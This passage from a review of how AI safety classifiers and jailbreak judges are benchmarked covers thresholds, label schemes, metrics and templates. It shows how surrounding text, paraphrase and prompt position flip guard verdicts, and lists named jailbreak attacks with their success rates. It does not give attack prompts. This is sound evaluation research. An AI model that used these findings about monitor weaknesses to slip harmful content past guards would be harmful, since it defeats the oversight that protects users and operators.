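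*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* compares models at an FPR of at most 10%. On one of its two tracks, Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard differ by less than 2 points in area under the curve (0.913 and 0.897), but at the FPR limit Llama Guard 4 catches 83% of the harmful cases and Qwen3Guard 69%. Llama Guard 4 leads on both measures, but the areas barely indicate how large its lead is at that FPR. On the other track, which covers injection attacks, Llama Guard 4 catches 49% and Qwen3Guard 24% at the same limit.

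*Gate AI* (2026) reports results for a classifier called Gate at two thresholds. One keeps the FPR at or below 1% across 16 pooled data sets, and the testers chose it on held-out parts of the data. The other maximises F1. The held-out parts come from the same 16 sources as the rest, so the results don't show whether the 1% limit would hold on a new source. The report also plots Gate against competitors' published results. Those results come from whatever settings the competitors' own testers used, and the scores might improve if someone tuned the competitors to the same target.

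Choosing a model's threshold on the test set inflates its measured score, which gives it an advantage over a competitor whose threshold is fixed at 0.5. Suppose two thresholds each have a true F1 of 80%, and sampling error moves each measured score by a standard deviation of 4 points. If the errors are independent, a tester who reports the higher score will get 82.3% on average. Neighbouring thresholds share most of their errors, so choosing between two of them adds less bias, but a tester who scans 100 thresholds has many more chances to find one that scores well by luck.

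The benefit grows if the tester picks a new threshold for every benchmark, because each threshold then also fits that benchmark's base rate and definition of harm, which an operator may not know in advance.

### Labels between safe and unsafe

Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label works much like a band between two thresholds. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the developers split the training data in half and trained two models on each half, a more permissive one with extra safe examples and a stricter one with extra unsafe examples. Each pair then labelled the other half, and items the two models disagreed on became "controversial".

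A test with a version of the model that has about 4 billion parameters fits this description. When trained without the middle label, this version scored 71.1 on ToxicChat, between 66.2 in strict mode (controversial counts as unsafe) and 80.9 in loose mode (controversial counts as safe). On Aegis it scored 86.1, between 90.9 in strict mode and 75.3 in loose mode.

For the largest version, the table compares the published averages, which switch between modes, with averages calculated from the same results using one mode throughout.

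| Test items | Strict throughout | Loose throughout | Published average | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 86.2 | 86.3 | 90.0 | 87.0 |
| English responses | 83.6 | 82.4 | 83.9 | 79.9 |
| Chinese prompts | 81.5 | 78.6 | 85.1 | 68.4 |
| Chinese responses | 85.9 | 85.3 | 87.1 | 63.0 |
| Multilingual prompts | 85.0 | 48.8 | 85.0 | 80.9 |
| Multilingual responses | 77.2 | 77.5 | 77.6 | 74.0 |

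Qwen3Guard leads in both modes in four of the six rows. On English prompts, its lead depends on switching modes, as the first section explained. On multilingual prompts, it ranks first in strict mode but falls far behind in loose mode, with an especially steep drop in Arabic from 88.4 to 43.5. The published average of 85.0 doesn't show how much the choice of mode matters.

The modes differ less on responses than on prompts. The Qwen Team suggests that benchmark developers disagree more about prompts, with some accepting a borderline prompt if the model can still answer it safely and others wanting to block it at the start.

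*SEA-SafeguardBench* labels some prompts "sensitive", so the ambiguity is in the reference labels instead of the classifier's output. It counts these prompts as safe and also reports results without them. The published rates are detailed enough to estimate counts for the English content-generation prompts, which include 335 harmful, 788 sensitive and 382 safe items. Gemma flagged about 448 of the sensitive prompts and Llama Guard about 119. The table shows the F1 scores these counts imply under three scoring rules.

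| Treatment of sensitive prompts | Llama Guard 3 8B | Gemma-3-it 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Count as safe | 54 | 51 |
| Leave out | 66 | 84 |
| Count as harmful | 41 | 77 |

Llama Guard leads by about 2 points under the developers' main rule and trails by 18 and 36 points under the other two. Gemma's 448 flags on sensitive prompts are false alarms if those prompts count as safe and correct detections if they count as harmful.

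All three rules are defensible for items that annotators could not agree on. For items most annotators considered sensitive, the choice also depends on what an operator wants to block.

### F1 or area under the precision-recall curve

GuardBench, a benchmark of 40 safety data sets with a public leaderboard, ranks guard models by F1. The paper rejects AUPRC because it found that the metric overemphasises precision at the expense of recall and hides important performance differences.

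In the *SEA-SafeguardBench* results, AUPRC hides a large difference in recall between two classifiers. On English prompts in the general part, ShieldGemma 2B has an AUPRC of 83.1 and LakeraGuard, a commercial service, has 82.4, but their F1 scores and false positive rates imply that ShieldGemma 2B flagged only about 30% of the harmful prompts, while LakeraGuard flagged about 70%.

The explanation in GuardBench is less convincing. AUPRC weights all recall levels equally, so it doesn't reward a classifier for low recall. ShieldGemma 2B has low recall at the threshold used for F1, and lowering the threshold would raise recall but cause more false alarms. F1 suits an operator who will keep that threshold, while AUPRC is a better guide to what tuning could achieve. F1 also has a weakness, since flagging every prompt in this test would score almost 29 points higher than ShieldGemma 2B's 44.8.

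The choice of metric often affects rankings. AUPRC and F1 order 50 of the 231 pairs of systems differently when scores are averaged over the eight languages in the general part. Many of these differences are small, but in 13 pairs one system leads by more than 5 points on AUPRC and the other leads by more than 5 points on F1. Llama Guard 3 8B ranks first of the 22 systems on AUPRC and ninth on F1.

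### Averaging across data sets and metrics

An average over several data sets can pool all the items (a micro average) or weight each data set's score equally (a macro average). *Gate AI* reports both. The Llama Guard and Gemma scores in the table of sensitive prompts are micro averages. The developers publish macro averages of 49.4 for Llama Guard and 48.8 for Gemma, with sensitive prompts counted as safe. These weight seven countries equally, although Myanmar has only 8 harmful prompts in this set and the Philippines has 85. Llama Guard leads by more than 2 points in the micro average but by only 0.6 in the macro average.

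Averaging across metrics involves judging what matters. *SoK* (2025) ranks jailbreak defences by the mean of five rescaled measures: two of protection against attacks, plus false positives, delay and memory use. Prompt-Guard comes first despite a weak result on one of the protection measures. GuardReasoner protects better but ranks lower because it is slower, needs more computing resources and interferes more with harmless use. Delay and memory use make up two-fifths of the score, so an operator with spare computing power has reason to give them less weight and might then choose a different system.

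## Re-running classifiers with different prompts and text processing

Saved scores can't show how a classifier would have responded to a different prompt, so a tester has to run it again, changing only one part of the input.

A tester who re-runs a classifier with a changed prompt or message has to know the correct verdict after the change before counting a different answer as an error. Listing the same rules in another order should not affect the verdict, but deleting the only rule that a message breaks should. The correct verdict is easy to work out for a reordered list and harder for a reworded message, because the new wording may not mean quite the same thing.

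### Policy wording and category lists

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, made both kinds of change to the policy in the prompt. They first shuffled the rules without changing the rules themselves or the conversations. They tested models including DynaGuard-8B, a guard model built to follow whatever policy the operator supplies, and Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model that can answer directly or reason first.

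| Model | Accuracy, original order | Mean accuracy, shuffled | Consistent verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 74.2% | 87% |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 72.8% | 80% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.7% | 67.1% | 66% |

DynaGuard led Qwen3-4B with reasoning by 4.4 points when the rules were in their original order but trailed it by about 3.5 points after they were shuffled. Rule order doesn't affect whether a conversation breaks a rule, so this reversal comes entirely from errors. However, the experiment used only three orderings and one data set, and Li and colleagues use the result to argue for their own guard model.

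Deleting only the rule that each unsafe conversation broke made "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B then switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% with reasoning, but DynaGuard switched in only 36%. DynaGuard was probably flagging content that it had learned during training to treat as harmful, whether or not the policy still covered it. Some of those flags may be defensible, since another rule could forbid the same conduct. Deleting the whole policy made the models label nearly everything safe, so DynaGuard's verdicts do depend on having rules in the prompt, but they don't reliably depend on the rule that applies.

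Replacing one policy with another changes the definition of harm as well as the prompt. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) reports that WildGuard, whose template contains no category list, did much worse on benchmarks with custom policies. This result matters to an operator who needs a custom policy, but it isn't evidence that WildGuard misapplies the definition it learned in training.

Most tests use a single policy. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) criticises earlier work for this and tests image classifiers under five policies, while *SafePyramid* (2026) finds a similar gap for text. According to *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), recognising unsafe images and adjusting to a changed policy are different capabilities. A ranking under one policy may therefore be a poor guide for an operator who uses another. Policies can differ greatly. For example, operators of *SingGuard* (2026)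 can apply its full list of more than 80 risk types, a subset, or new rules.

### Chat templates

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. It also ran five of them on the same prompts with seven templates, six in the style of particular guard models and one generic.

| Model | Accuracy with own template | Lowest | Highest | Swing |
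|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.8% | 85.8% | 86.8% | 1.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 81.1% | 81.1% | 82.3% | 1.2 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.2% | 48.6% | 69.3% | 20.7 |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 60.4% | 54.3% | 61.1% | 6.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.2% | 59.1% | 62.4% | 3.3 |

Qwen3Guard ranks first and Granite Guardian second with all seven templates. Qwen3Guard leads by 3.8 to 5.2 points, and Granite Guardian is at least 12 points ahead of the next model. The other three models finish in four different orders, and the relative order of each pair changes at least once. ShieldGemma comes third with four templates, fourth with one and last with two.

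The swings of about 1 point may be mostly run-to-run variation. Young's main results also use a prompt specific to each model, and they differ from the own-template scores in the table by 0.1 to 0.8 points.

ShieldGemma's 20.7-point swing is far too large for that explanation, but few operators would run the model with a generic template or one designed for a competitor. If only each model's own template is a reasonable choice, most of the swing is irrelevant to a practical comparison. It does matter to a researcher who wants to use one template for every model to be fair, because that choice could put ShieldGemma third or last.

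A guard's score also depends on what the labels count as harm. Young labels 135 of the 145 prompts written for the study as ones guards should refuse, including a customer's plea for a late refund after a death in the family. A guard whose categories cover violence, crime and similar harms has no rule against such a plea. Qwen3Guard's accuracy was 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on these 145. Young suspects that Qwen3Guard's training data included the public benchmarks, but a mismatch between its categories and the new labels would also lower its score on the new prompts.

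### Prompts written by the evaluator

Some models come without a fixed template, so the evaluator has to write one. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* discloses every prompt it used. The company made the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which develops several of the guards in it, and says that it conducted the analysis independently. It ran each model on 7,232 prompts from three public data sets and reports the average F1. The models fall into four groups:

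- Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard, two families of NVIDIA guards and OpenAI's moderation service received the messages through their own templates or interfaces.
- WildGuard and two other NVIDIA models used templates from their developers' documentation.
- gpt-oss-safeguard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma need a policy or criterion, which Artificial Analysis wrote.
- gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, which are general-purpose models, received a short classification instruction that Artificial Analysis also wrote.

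This is a fair comparison for a buyer who wants to know how each product performs when set up as documented, but it is weaker evidence on whether specialised training helps. The gpt-oss-safeguard prompt defines its terms, lists the forbidden content, makes exceptions for harmless mentions of sensitive topics and gives six examples. The plain gpt-oss models received only an instruction to classify whether a guardrail should block the content and a format for the answer. A gap between the two models' results could therefore come from the training or the prompt, and running both models on both prompts would separate these effects. Artificial Analysis calls the gpt-oss results exploratory.

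An evaluator's prompt can also give a model an advantage. One of the three data sets, XSTest, contains 250 safe prompts with words that often appear in unsafe requests, and the exception for harmless mentions in gpt-oss-safeguard's prompt covers these cases. Guards that ran on their own templates had no such instruction from the evaluator. ShieldGemma was at a disadvantage because the guideline written for it covers more than the four categories that Google advertises. Each model ran with only one prompt, so the comparison doesn't measure how much different wording would change the scores.

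### Paraphrases

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) reworded the chatbot's responses while keeping the guard model and its threshold of 0.5 fixed. They used a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, to write the paraphrases and filter out any it classified as having a different meaning. They tested large and small versions of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma. For each response, they checked whether any paraphrase received a different label from the original.

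Such a flip was rare when the guard confidently labelled the original safe, occurring for 0.06% to 0.80% of those responses, depending on the guard. The range was 24% to 83% for responses with ambiguous scores and 36% to 75% for those confidently labelled unsafe. The high rates were probably calculated from small groups, since 76.92% is 10 of 13 and 35.71% is 5 of 14. They also depend on the number of paraphrases, because a single flip is enough for a response to count, just as a single success is enough for any-of-K ASR.

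The clearest errors involve refusals that the researchers wrote or checked by hand. Llama Guard 3 8B gave each of 19 alternative refusals an average safety score of at least 0.95. But for at least one user prompt, each of 12 alternatives had a score that differed from the standard refusal's by more than 0.9. A polite refusal is safe in any wording, so flagging one is a mistake, though the averages suggest this rarely happens.

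Other flips are harder to call errors because the paraphrase changed the meaning. One paraphrase turned a formal statement that people must return to their national jurisdictions into a demand that they go back to their own country, which is a familiar xenophobic taunt. The safety score fell from 0.50 to 0.02. In another pair, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", which allows authorised people in, and the score rose from 0.21 to 0.90.

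Pinneri and Louizos checked their paraphrase filter on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Without an extra confidence cut-off, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close enough in meaning. This share, the filter's precision, should be higher on real paraphrases, because most of them probably keep the meaning. If 80% of them did, the same error rates would give a precision of about 96%. But the filter may do worse on subtle changes of tone, which can decide whether a sentence is hateful.

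The kind of paraphrase affects which guard looks most stable. Paraphrasing in styles such as legalese and pirate talk raised flips among confidently safe responses to between 6% and 49%. Granite Guardian 8B, the most stable of the six guards on ordinary paraphrases, came fifth on these. The study measures flips and doesn't rank the guards by accuracy on the reworded text, so it doesn't show whether paraphrasing would change a leaderboard.

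Even the flip rate depends on how the analyst groups the responses. After the temperature scaling described in the previous section, the rate for ShieldGemma's ambiguous responses fell from 50% to 3%, only because the scaling moved responses between confidence groups.

### Surrounding text and position

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which adds retrieved documents to a user's question before the model answers it. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether harmless documents change a guard's verdict. Five guards classified each of 6,795 harmful questions, first alone and then with five Wikipedia passages. The guards were Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and the two gpt-oss models, which used Llama Guard's classification prompt instead of one written for them.

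The passages changed 3% to 24% of the verdicts, depending on the guard, with an average of 10.9%. The questions remained just as harmful, and on average 72% of the changes went from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable. About 90% of its changes went from right to wrong, which implies it caught about 19 percentage points fewer harmful questions. The gpt-oss models missed fewer harmful questions than the Llama Guard models and changed fewer verdicts, so the passages seem to have widened their lead over Llama Guard 4.

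The researchers then had the guards classify chatbot responses, adding the passages only to the question and leaving the response unchanged. This changed 8.4% of verdicts on average. The guards' stability ranking differed from the one for questions, with gpt-oss-20B falling from second to last and Llama Guard 4 moving from the least stable Llama Guard to the most stable.

Length alone doesn't explain the changes. A single passage produced most of the effect, and using ten added little for most guards. Replacing relevant passages with random ones made three guards more stable on questions but made Llama Guard 4 less stable.

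*Safety Reconstructed* tests how the position of harmful content affects guard models by adding harmless filler to a prompt and moving the phrase that makes it harmful to the beginning, middle or end. Several guards' F1 dropped sharply when the phrase came early in a long prompt. The paper attributes this to most guard models processing text from left to right and giving a verdict after the last word. Its own guard, LLaDA-Guard, is a masked-diffusion model that hides parts of the text, measures how well it can restore them under the labels "safe" and "unsafe", and chooses the label that gives the better restoration. It can use the words on both sides of each gap, and its F1 stayed close to its peak wherever the phrase was. The paper reports each guard's F1 relative to its own best score, so the results show how much each guard drops but not which has the highest F1 at a given position.

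### The same response after a safe and an unsafe prompt

A guard that checks responses should judge what the chatbot wrote, not what the user asked for. *Safety Reconstructed* tests this by pairing each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. The table shows how much the share of responses that each guard labelled unsafe increased when the prompt was unsafe.

| Guard | Increase in "unsafe" verdicts, in points |
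|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 42.4 |
| WildGuard | 30.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.8 |
| Granite Guardian | 14.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 13.2 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 6.0 |
| NemoGuard | 0.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.0 |

NemoGuard and ShieldGemma use separate templates for prompts and responses. A shared template gives the guard the whole conversation and similar instructions for both tasks, so a harmful request can trigger an "unsafe" verdict even when the chatbot refused it. A separate response template has the guard judge only the response. If the template also omits the user's prompt, the input is identical in both conditions and the verdict can't change. The two guards' unsafe probabilities rose by 1 to 2 points on average, so the prompt may still have had some influence.

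This effect could distort a ranking. If every safe response in a test followed a harmful prompt instead of a harmless one, Qwen3Guard's false positive rate would rise by about 42 points and Llama Guard 4's by about 13. The gap between them would change by about 29 points even though the responses were the same. The added flags are errors only if the responses are safe after both kinds of prompt. A refusal is safe after either, but "Great idea, go ahead" becomes harmful when it follows a plan for an assault instead of a question about gardening.

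The same problem may explain an odd result in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025). The system replaced a response with a stock refusal if a classifier scored it 0.5 or higher. When the same classifier scored the final exchanges, 90% of jailbreak attempts still counted as successful. If the threshold was the same both times, the classifier must have been flagging the refusals, probably because each exchange still contained the attack prompt.

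### Truncation, spelling and hosted services

None of these experiments varies where testers cut off long inputs. She et al. left Llama Guard 2 out of runs with eight or more passages because the text exceeded the model's input limit on most questions. Cutting the text would have kept the model in the comparison but might have removed the harmful question, depending on which end they cut.

The experiments don't isolate the effects of capital letters, emoji or spelling either. The pirate paraphrases include unusual spellings, but they also change the vocabulary and tone. Pinneri and Louizos cite studies from 2020 and 2021 in which small edits changed the predictions of older text classifiers. Those studies are a reason to test current guards the same way, but they can't show how large the effect would be.

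Results from hosted moderation services are also uncertain because the provider can update the underlying model, whereas a tester can keep the same version of a downloaded model. Artificial Analysis used OpenAI's service through its public interface and ran all the other models itself, while Young excluded commercial services because their terms restrict adversarial testing. Neither measures whether a service's scores drift over time. Measuring drift would require sending the same messages on several dates, with repeated runs on each date to separate drift from ordinary variation.

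### Reading the classifier's answer

Guards that write their verdict as text sometimes write something other than a verdict. Young used a program that looked for yes-or-no answers, tagged scores, safety labels, and keywords that suggest refusal or permission. In the template experiment, it found no valid verdict in 13% to 21% of Nemotron's outputs. Some guards answered the user instead of classifying the message. Nemotron did this in 13.6% of its responses in the main test and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1%.

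Young defines accuracy as the share of prompts on which the classification matches the expected outcome, so a missing verdict presumably counts as an error. Nemotron's accuracy with its own template was 60.4%, but if 13% to 21% of those outputs had no verdict, its accuracy on the rest was between 69% and 76%. That would move it from fourth to third among the five models if the others always gave verdicts.

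An operator can't leave out messages that have no verdict, however, and has to either block or allow them. Blocking them all would be correct for harmful prompts, which make up 65% of Young's test, and a false alarm for safe ones. Allowing them all would miss the harmful prompts and be correct for the safe ones. Readers can work out all of these scores if a report gives the number of missing verdicts separately for harmful and safe prompts.

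Limits on output length can also produce missing verdicts. Young allowed 128 tokens per answer, and a guard that reasons at length could run out before reaching its verdict. Artificial Analysis set a separate limit for each model. It also converted every answer to "safe" or "unsafe", which for Qwen3Guard means deciding whether "controversial" counts as safe or unsafe. On ToxicChat, one of its three data sets, that decision changes the F1 of the largest Qwen3Guard model by 14 points (see the first section), which alone would move the three-set average by between 4 and 5 points.

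The method of extracting a verdict can matter even when every answer is valid. *Safety Reconstructed* also tested LLaDA-Guard by having it predict the word "safe" or "unsafe" directly, using the same weights. Its average F1 over five data sets was about 79, compared with 83 for its usual method. That difference moves it from almost level with WildGuard at the top of 13 models to sixth place. LLaDA-Guard's training was designed for the usual method, so an operator would have little reason to choose the direct one.

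### Combinations of choices

None of these studies varies policy wording, template, paraphrase, surrounding text and parsing together across many guards. Young's 35 combinations of model and template cover five guards but vary only the template. Abdulkadir tested 48 configurations of one chat model with one classifier, using 50 prompts from each of three data sets. The configurations varied the chat model's system prompt and the filter setting, but not the classifier's own prompt.

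Testing one choice at a time can miss effects that appear only in combination. In the experiment by She and colleagues, for example, a tester who tried the passages only on questions would have chosen a less stable Llama Guard for checking responses.

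## Judging the same red-team responses in different ways

Red-team testers who save a model's responses can judge them again without repeating the attack. If the attack success rate then changes, the cause is the judge model, its prompt or the rule for counting a success.

### Rewording the judge's prompt

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, used one judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and changed only its prompt. Six target models each responded once to each of HarmBench's 400 requests, and the judge labelled every response under 12 prompts. All 12 defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the requested behaviour. The prompts differed in whether they told the judge to check the response claim by claim or give a single overall assessment, and in whether they gave it the persona of a safety expert. Zhang wrote three versions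 of each of the four combinations, intending them to be equivalent.

| Target model | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Swing in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 24.2 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 18.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 17.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 13.8 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 4.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 |

(Zhang calculated the swings before rounding.)

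Incidental differences in wording affected the results more than the planned differences between prompts. The harmful rate averaged 13.6% for prompts that asked for an overall assessment and 10.7% for claim-by-claim prompts, and the expert persona changed the average by only 1.5 points. Rewording a prompt while keeping these features the same moved a model's rate by up to 20.1 points. For example, DeepSeek's rate was 20.3% when the system prompt said "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation" and 37.5% when it said "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric".

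Most of the change in the harmful rate comes from the 100 copyright requests. Over all six models, their rate swung by 39.6 points. The next most sensitive category, misinformation, swung by 5.4, and harassment didn't change because the judge found no harmful responses in that category under any prompt. The six models' average rate ranges from 5.7% to 17.6%, and copyright requests can account for about 10 of those roughly 12 points. The published category swings imply that the combined rate for the other 300 requests changed by at most 3.5 points.

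Zhang suggests that copyright results are sensitive to the judge's prompt because it is debatable whether something like a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. The shared definition of harm probably adds to this sensitivity, since a passage from a novel isn't actionable information in any ordinary sense. A test without copyright requests might be much less sensitive to the prompt.

Zhang excluded the 4.6% of the judge's verdicts that were in an unreadable format. In an appendix, Zhang checks whether counting them as safe or harmful would change the conclusions and finds that it would not. However, with them excluded, GLM-5's swing is 6.4 points in the appendix but 18.6 in the main results, so the check is hard to rely on.

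### How often the prompts disagree about the order

The six rates tend to rise and fall together, so large swings can leave a ranking mostly intact. DeepSeek has the largest swing and also the highest harmful rate under every prompt. Zhang measures the stability of the ranking with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

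Tau ranges from −1 for exactly opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Six models make 15 pairs, so two rankings that differ in the order of one pair have a tau of (14 − 1) / 15, or 0.87. Tau averaged 0.89 across all pairs of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.80 to 0.96. This means that the rankings from two prompts differed, on average, in the order of fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models.

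Zhang also reports how often each pair of models reversed order, and these figures look far less reassuring. The table shows them next to a count of the published rates.

| Pair | First has higher rate | Tie | Second has higher rate | Zhang's reversal figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 and Sonnet | 9 prompts | 1 | 2 | 83.6% |
| Sonnet and Kimi | 11 prompts | 0 | 1 | 67.9% |
| Kimi and GPT-4.1 | 11 prompts | 1 | 0 | 55.8% |
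| GPT-4.1 and MiniMax | 11 prompts | 1 | 0 | 51.5% |

The other 11 pairs keep the same order under all 12 prompts. Zhang describes Sonnet and Kimi as "frequently reversed", but their order reverses under only one prompt, where Kimi's harmful rate is 0.6 points higher. Sonnet's rate is higher under the other 11 prompts, by 0.9 to 6.6 points.

The label comes from how the reversal figure is calculated. Zhang bootstrapped the requests, drawing 1,000 new sets from the original 400 with replacement. For each set, Zhang recalculated the rates under all 12 prompts and counted a reversal if the order flipped "across at least two prompts". This seems to mean that any two prompts gave different orders, in which case one prompt that differs from the other 11 is enough. Each set then has 12 chances to produce a different order, much as any-of-K ASR gives an attacker K chances, and random variation in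 the requests will cause some of the reversals.

Kimi has a higher rate than GPT-4.1 under 11 prompts and ties with it under the twelfth. Redrawing the requests breaks that tie in GPT-4.1's favour nearly half the time, so roughly half of the redrawn sets would contain a reversal for this pair even if the other 11 prompts never disagreed. A similar tie probably explains the 51.5% figure for GPT-4.1 and MiniMax.

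The 67.9% for Sonnet and Kimi combines sampling error with disagreement between prompts, and it would tend to rise if Zhang added more prompts, so it isn't the chance that a tester who picks one of these prompts will see Kimi score higher. GLM-5 and Sonnet are a better example of an unsettled order, because their published rates reverse under two prompts and differ by only 0.2 points under a third.

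Even when two models stay in the same order, the judge prompt can change the gap between them. DeepSeek's harmful rate is 5.0 points above GLM-5's under one prompt and 15.3 points above under another. Sonnet was both the judge and one of the targets. Nobody labelled the responses by hand, so the study can't show which prompt is most accurate or whether Sonnet judged its own responses fairly.

### Replacing the judge

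Nguyen and colleagues found much larger changes when they replaced the whole judging method. They ran eight attacks on three small models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using 50 requests from the AdvBench data set, and judged the results in three ways:

- Keyword matching counts a response as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list.
- A fine-tuned classifier, whose developers trained it on people's preferences between pairs of answers, gives a risk score. A score above 0.5 is a success.
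- Qwen3-30B, a general-purpose model, follows the written rubric of StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark. A refusal scores zero, and other responses score between 0 and 1 for how specific and convincing they are. Again, a score above 0.5 is a success.

The table shows each attack's ASR over the 150 combinations of request and model.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
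| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR (a model revises the prompt) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception (fictional scenes) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG (automated suffix search) | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN (genetic search) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| PAP (persuasion) | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| ICA (example conversations) | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

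The translation attack ranks first under keyword matching and last under the Qwen3 judge. The two methods order 20 of the 28 pairs of attacks differently, which gives a Kendall's tau of about −0.46. The classifier counts far more successes than the Qwen3 judge for translation but none for DeepInception, so it isn't simply stricter or more lenient than that judge.

Four of the attacks (translation, PAIR, rewriting and PAP) produced several candidate responses per request. Keyword matching counted a request as a success if any candidate passed, and the Qwen3 judge effectively did the same by taking the highest score. For the classifier, a separate scoring model first chose one candidate, so the classifier's results for these four attacks depend partly on that choice. The fall from 96.0% to 2.7% isn't affected, although the paper doesn't specify some details of the selection.

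In this case there is direct evidence that the classifier was the judge that was wrong. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 Vicuna responses to the translation attack that the scoring model had chosen, and 31 of them only translated the request back into English. Such a response contains no refusal phrase but gives no help. The classifier counted 40 of the 50 responses as successes, so at least 21 of those successes were back-translations.

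Nguyen and colleagues didn't validate the Qwen3 judge against independent labels. The judge also wasn't independent of two of the attacks, because the same model paraphrased the requests for PAP, the attack it ranks first, and assessed the intermediate steps of PAIR.

Averaged over the eight attacks, all three judging methods give Vicuna the highest ASR, followed by Qwen3-8B and then Llama 2. Their averages are 87%, 74% and 45% under keyword matching and 47%, 23% and 10% under the Qwen3 judge. The ranking of attacks, however, changes with the judging method, perhaps because attacks differ more than models do in the kind of response they produce.

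Most researchers now use better judges than keyword matching. Beyer and colleagues compared two common ones: HarmBench's classifier, built on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and StrongREJECT's judge, built on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They applied both to 5,269,564 responses from 10 attacks on 25 models, using the 300 HarmBench requests that don't concern copyright.

The StrongREJECT judge consistently gave lower ASRs, as expected from its stricter definition of success. But the size of the difference depended on the system, with biases of up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models. It varied even among four models derived from Mistral 7B. Beyer and colleagues conclude that rankings can change, but they plot the differences and don't count how often rankings reverse. They judged every intermediate attempt in each attack, so false positives could accumulate.

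In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid relying on any one judge. They scored five attacks that work over several turns of conversation on 159 HarmBench requests, first with each attack's own judge and then by counting only the successes that all three of the study's judges accepted. These are the results for Llama-3-8B.

| Attack | ASR with own judge | ASR when all three judges agree |
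|---|---|---|
| FITD | 93.1% | 25.2% |
| CoA | 83.7% | 41.5% |
| XTeaming | 76.6% | 59.5% |
| Crescendo | 61.0% | 52.8% |
| ActorBreaker | 52.2% | 29.6% |

Requiring agreement can only lower an attack's ASR, but the size of the drop varies by attack. On Llama-3-8B, FITD loses 68 points and falls from first to last, while Crescendo loses only 8. FITD also comes last under the agreement rule on the other three targets (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama-3-70B), and XTeaming comes first on all four.

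The comparison may be somewhat unfair to FITD. In these attacks the judge can also steer the conversation and decide when to stop. A lenient judge may end an attack at a half-successful response, when another turn might have produced one that all three judges would accept. Re-judging the saved conversations can't show what that turn would have produced. The attacks compared here also kept their original, unequal budgets.

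The effects of judge models and judge prompts are easy to confuse. In a second experiment, Zhang used three judge models but gave each one different prompts, and the mean tau fell from 0.89 to 0.74. GLM-5 was probably more lenient than Sonnet, although it had the highest average harmful rate of the three judges (14.2%, against 7.9% for Sonnet and 8.6% for MiniMax M2). GLM-5 had received only the third version of each prompt, and Sonnet had been strictest under those versions in the first experiment, averaging 17.0% on the same four prompts. A cleaner design would give every prompt to every judge.

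### Strict and lenient definitions of success

One set of labels can yield two ASRs. In *MUSE*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 as a judge to sort responses into five levels, from full compliance to no usable response. The "hard" ASR counts only full compliance, while the "soft" ASR also counts partial compliance, meaning an incomplete response that someone could still act on. The table shows both ASRs for Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually over a conversation, with 200 requests per model.

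| Target model | Strict ("hard") ASR | Lenient ("soft") ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 84% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 34% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 20% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13% | 49% |

Gemini 3 Flash rises from fourth to second under the lenient rule, passing GPT-4o and Qwen3-Omni. The other five models keep their order. With 200 requests, and without pairing the results by request, two models at these rates must differ by about 8 or 9 points for a 95% interval to exclude zero. Of the gaps in these two reversals, only the 10-point lenient gap between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o is that large. The strict results are too close to show that Gemini 3 Flash is the safer model under the strict rule.

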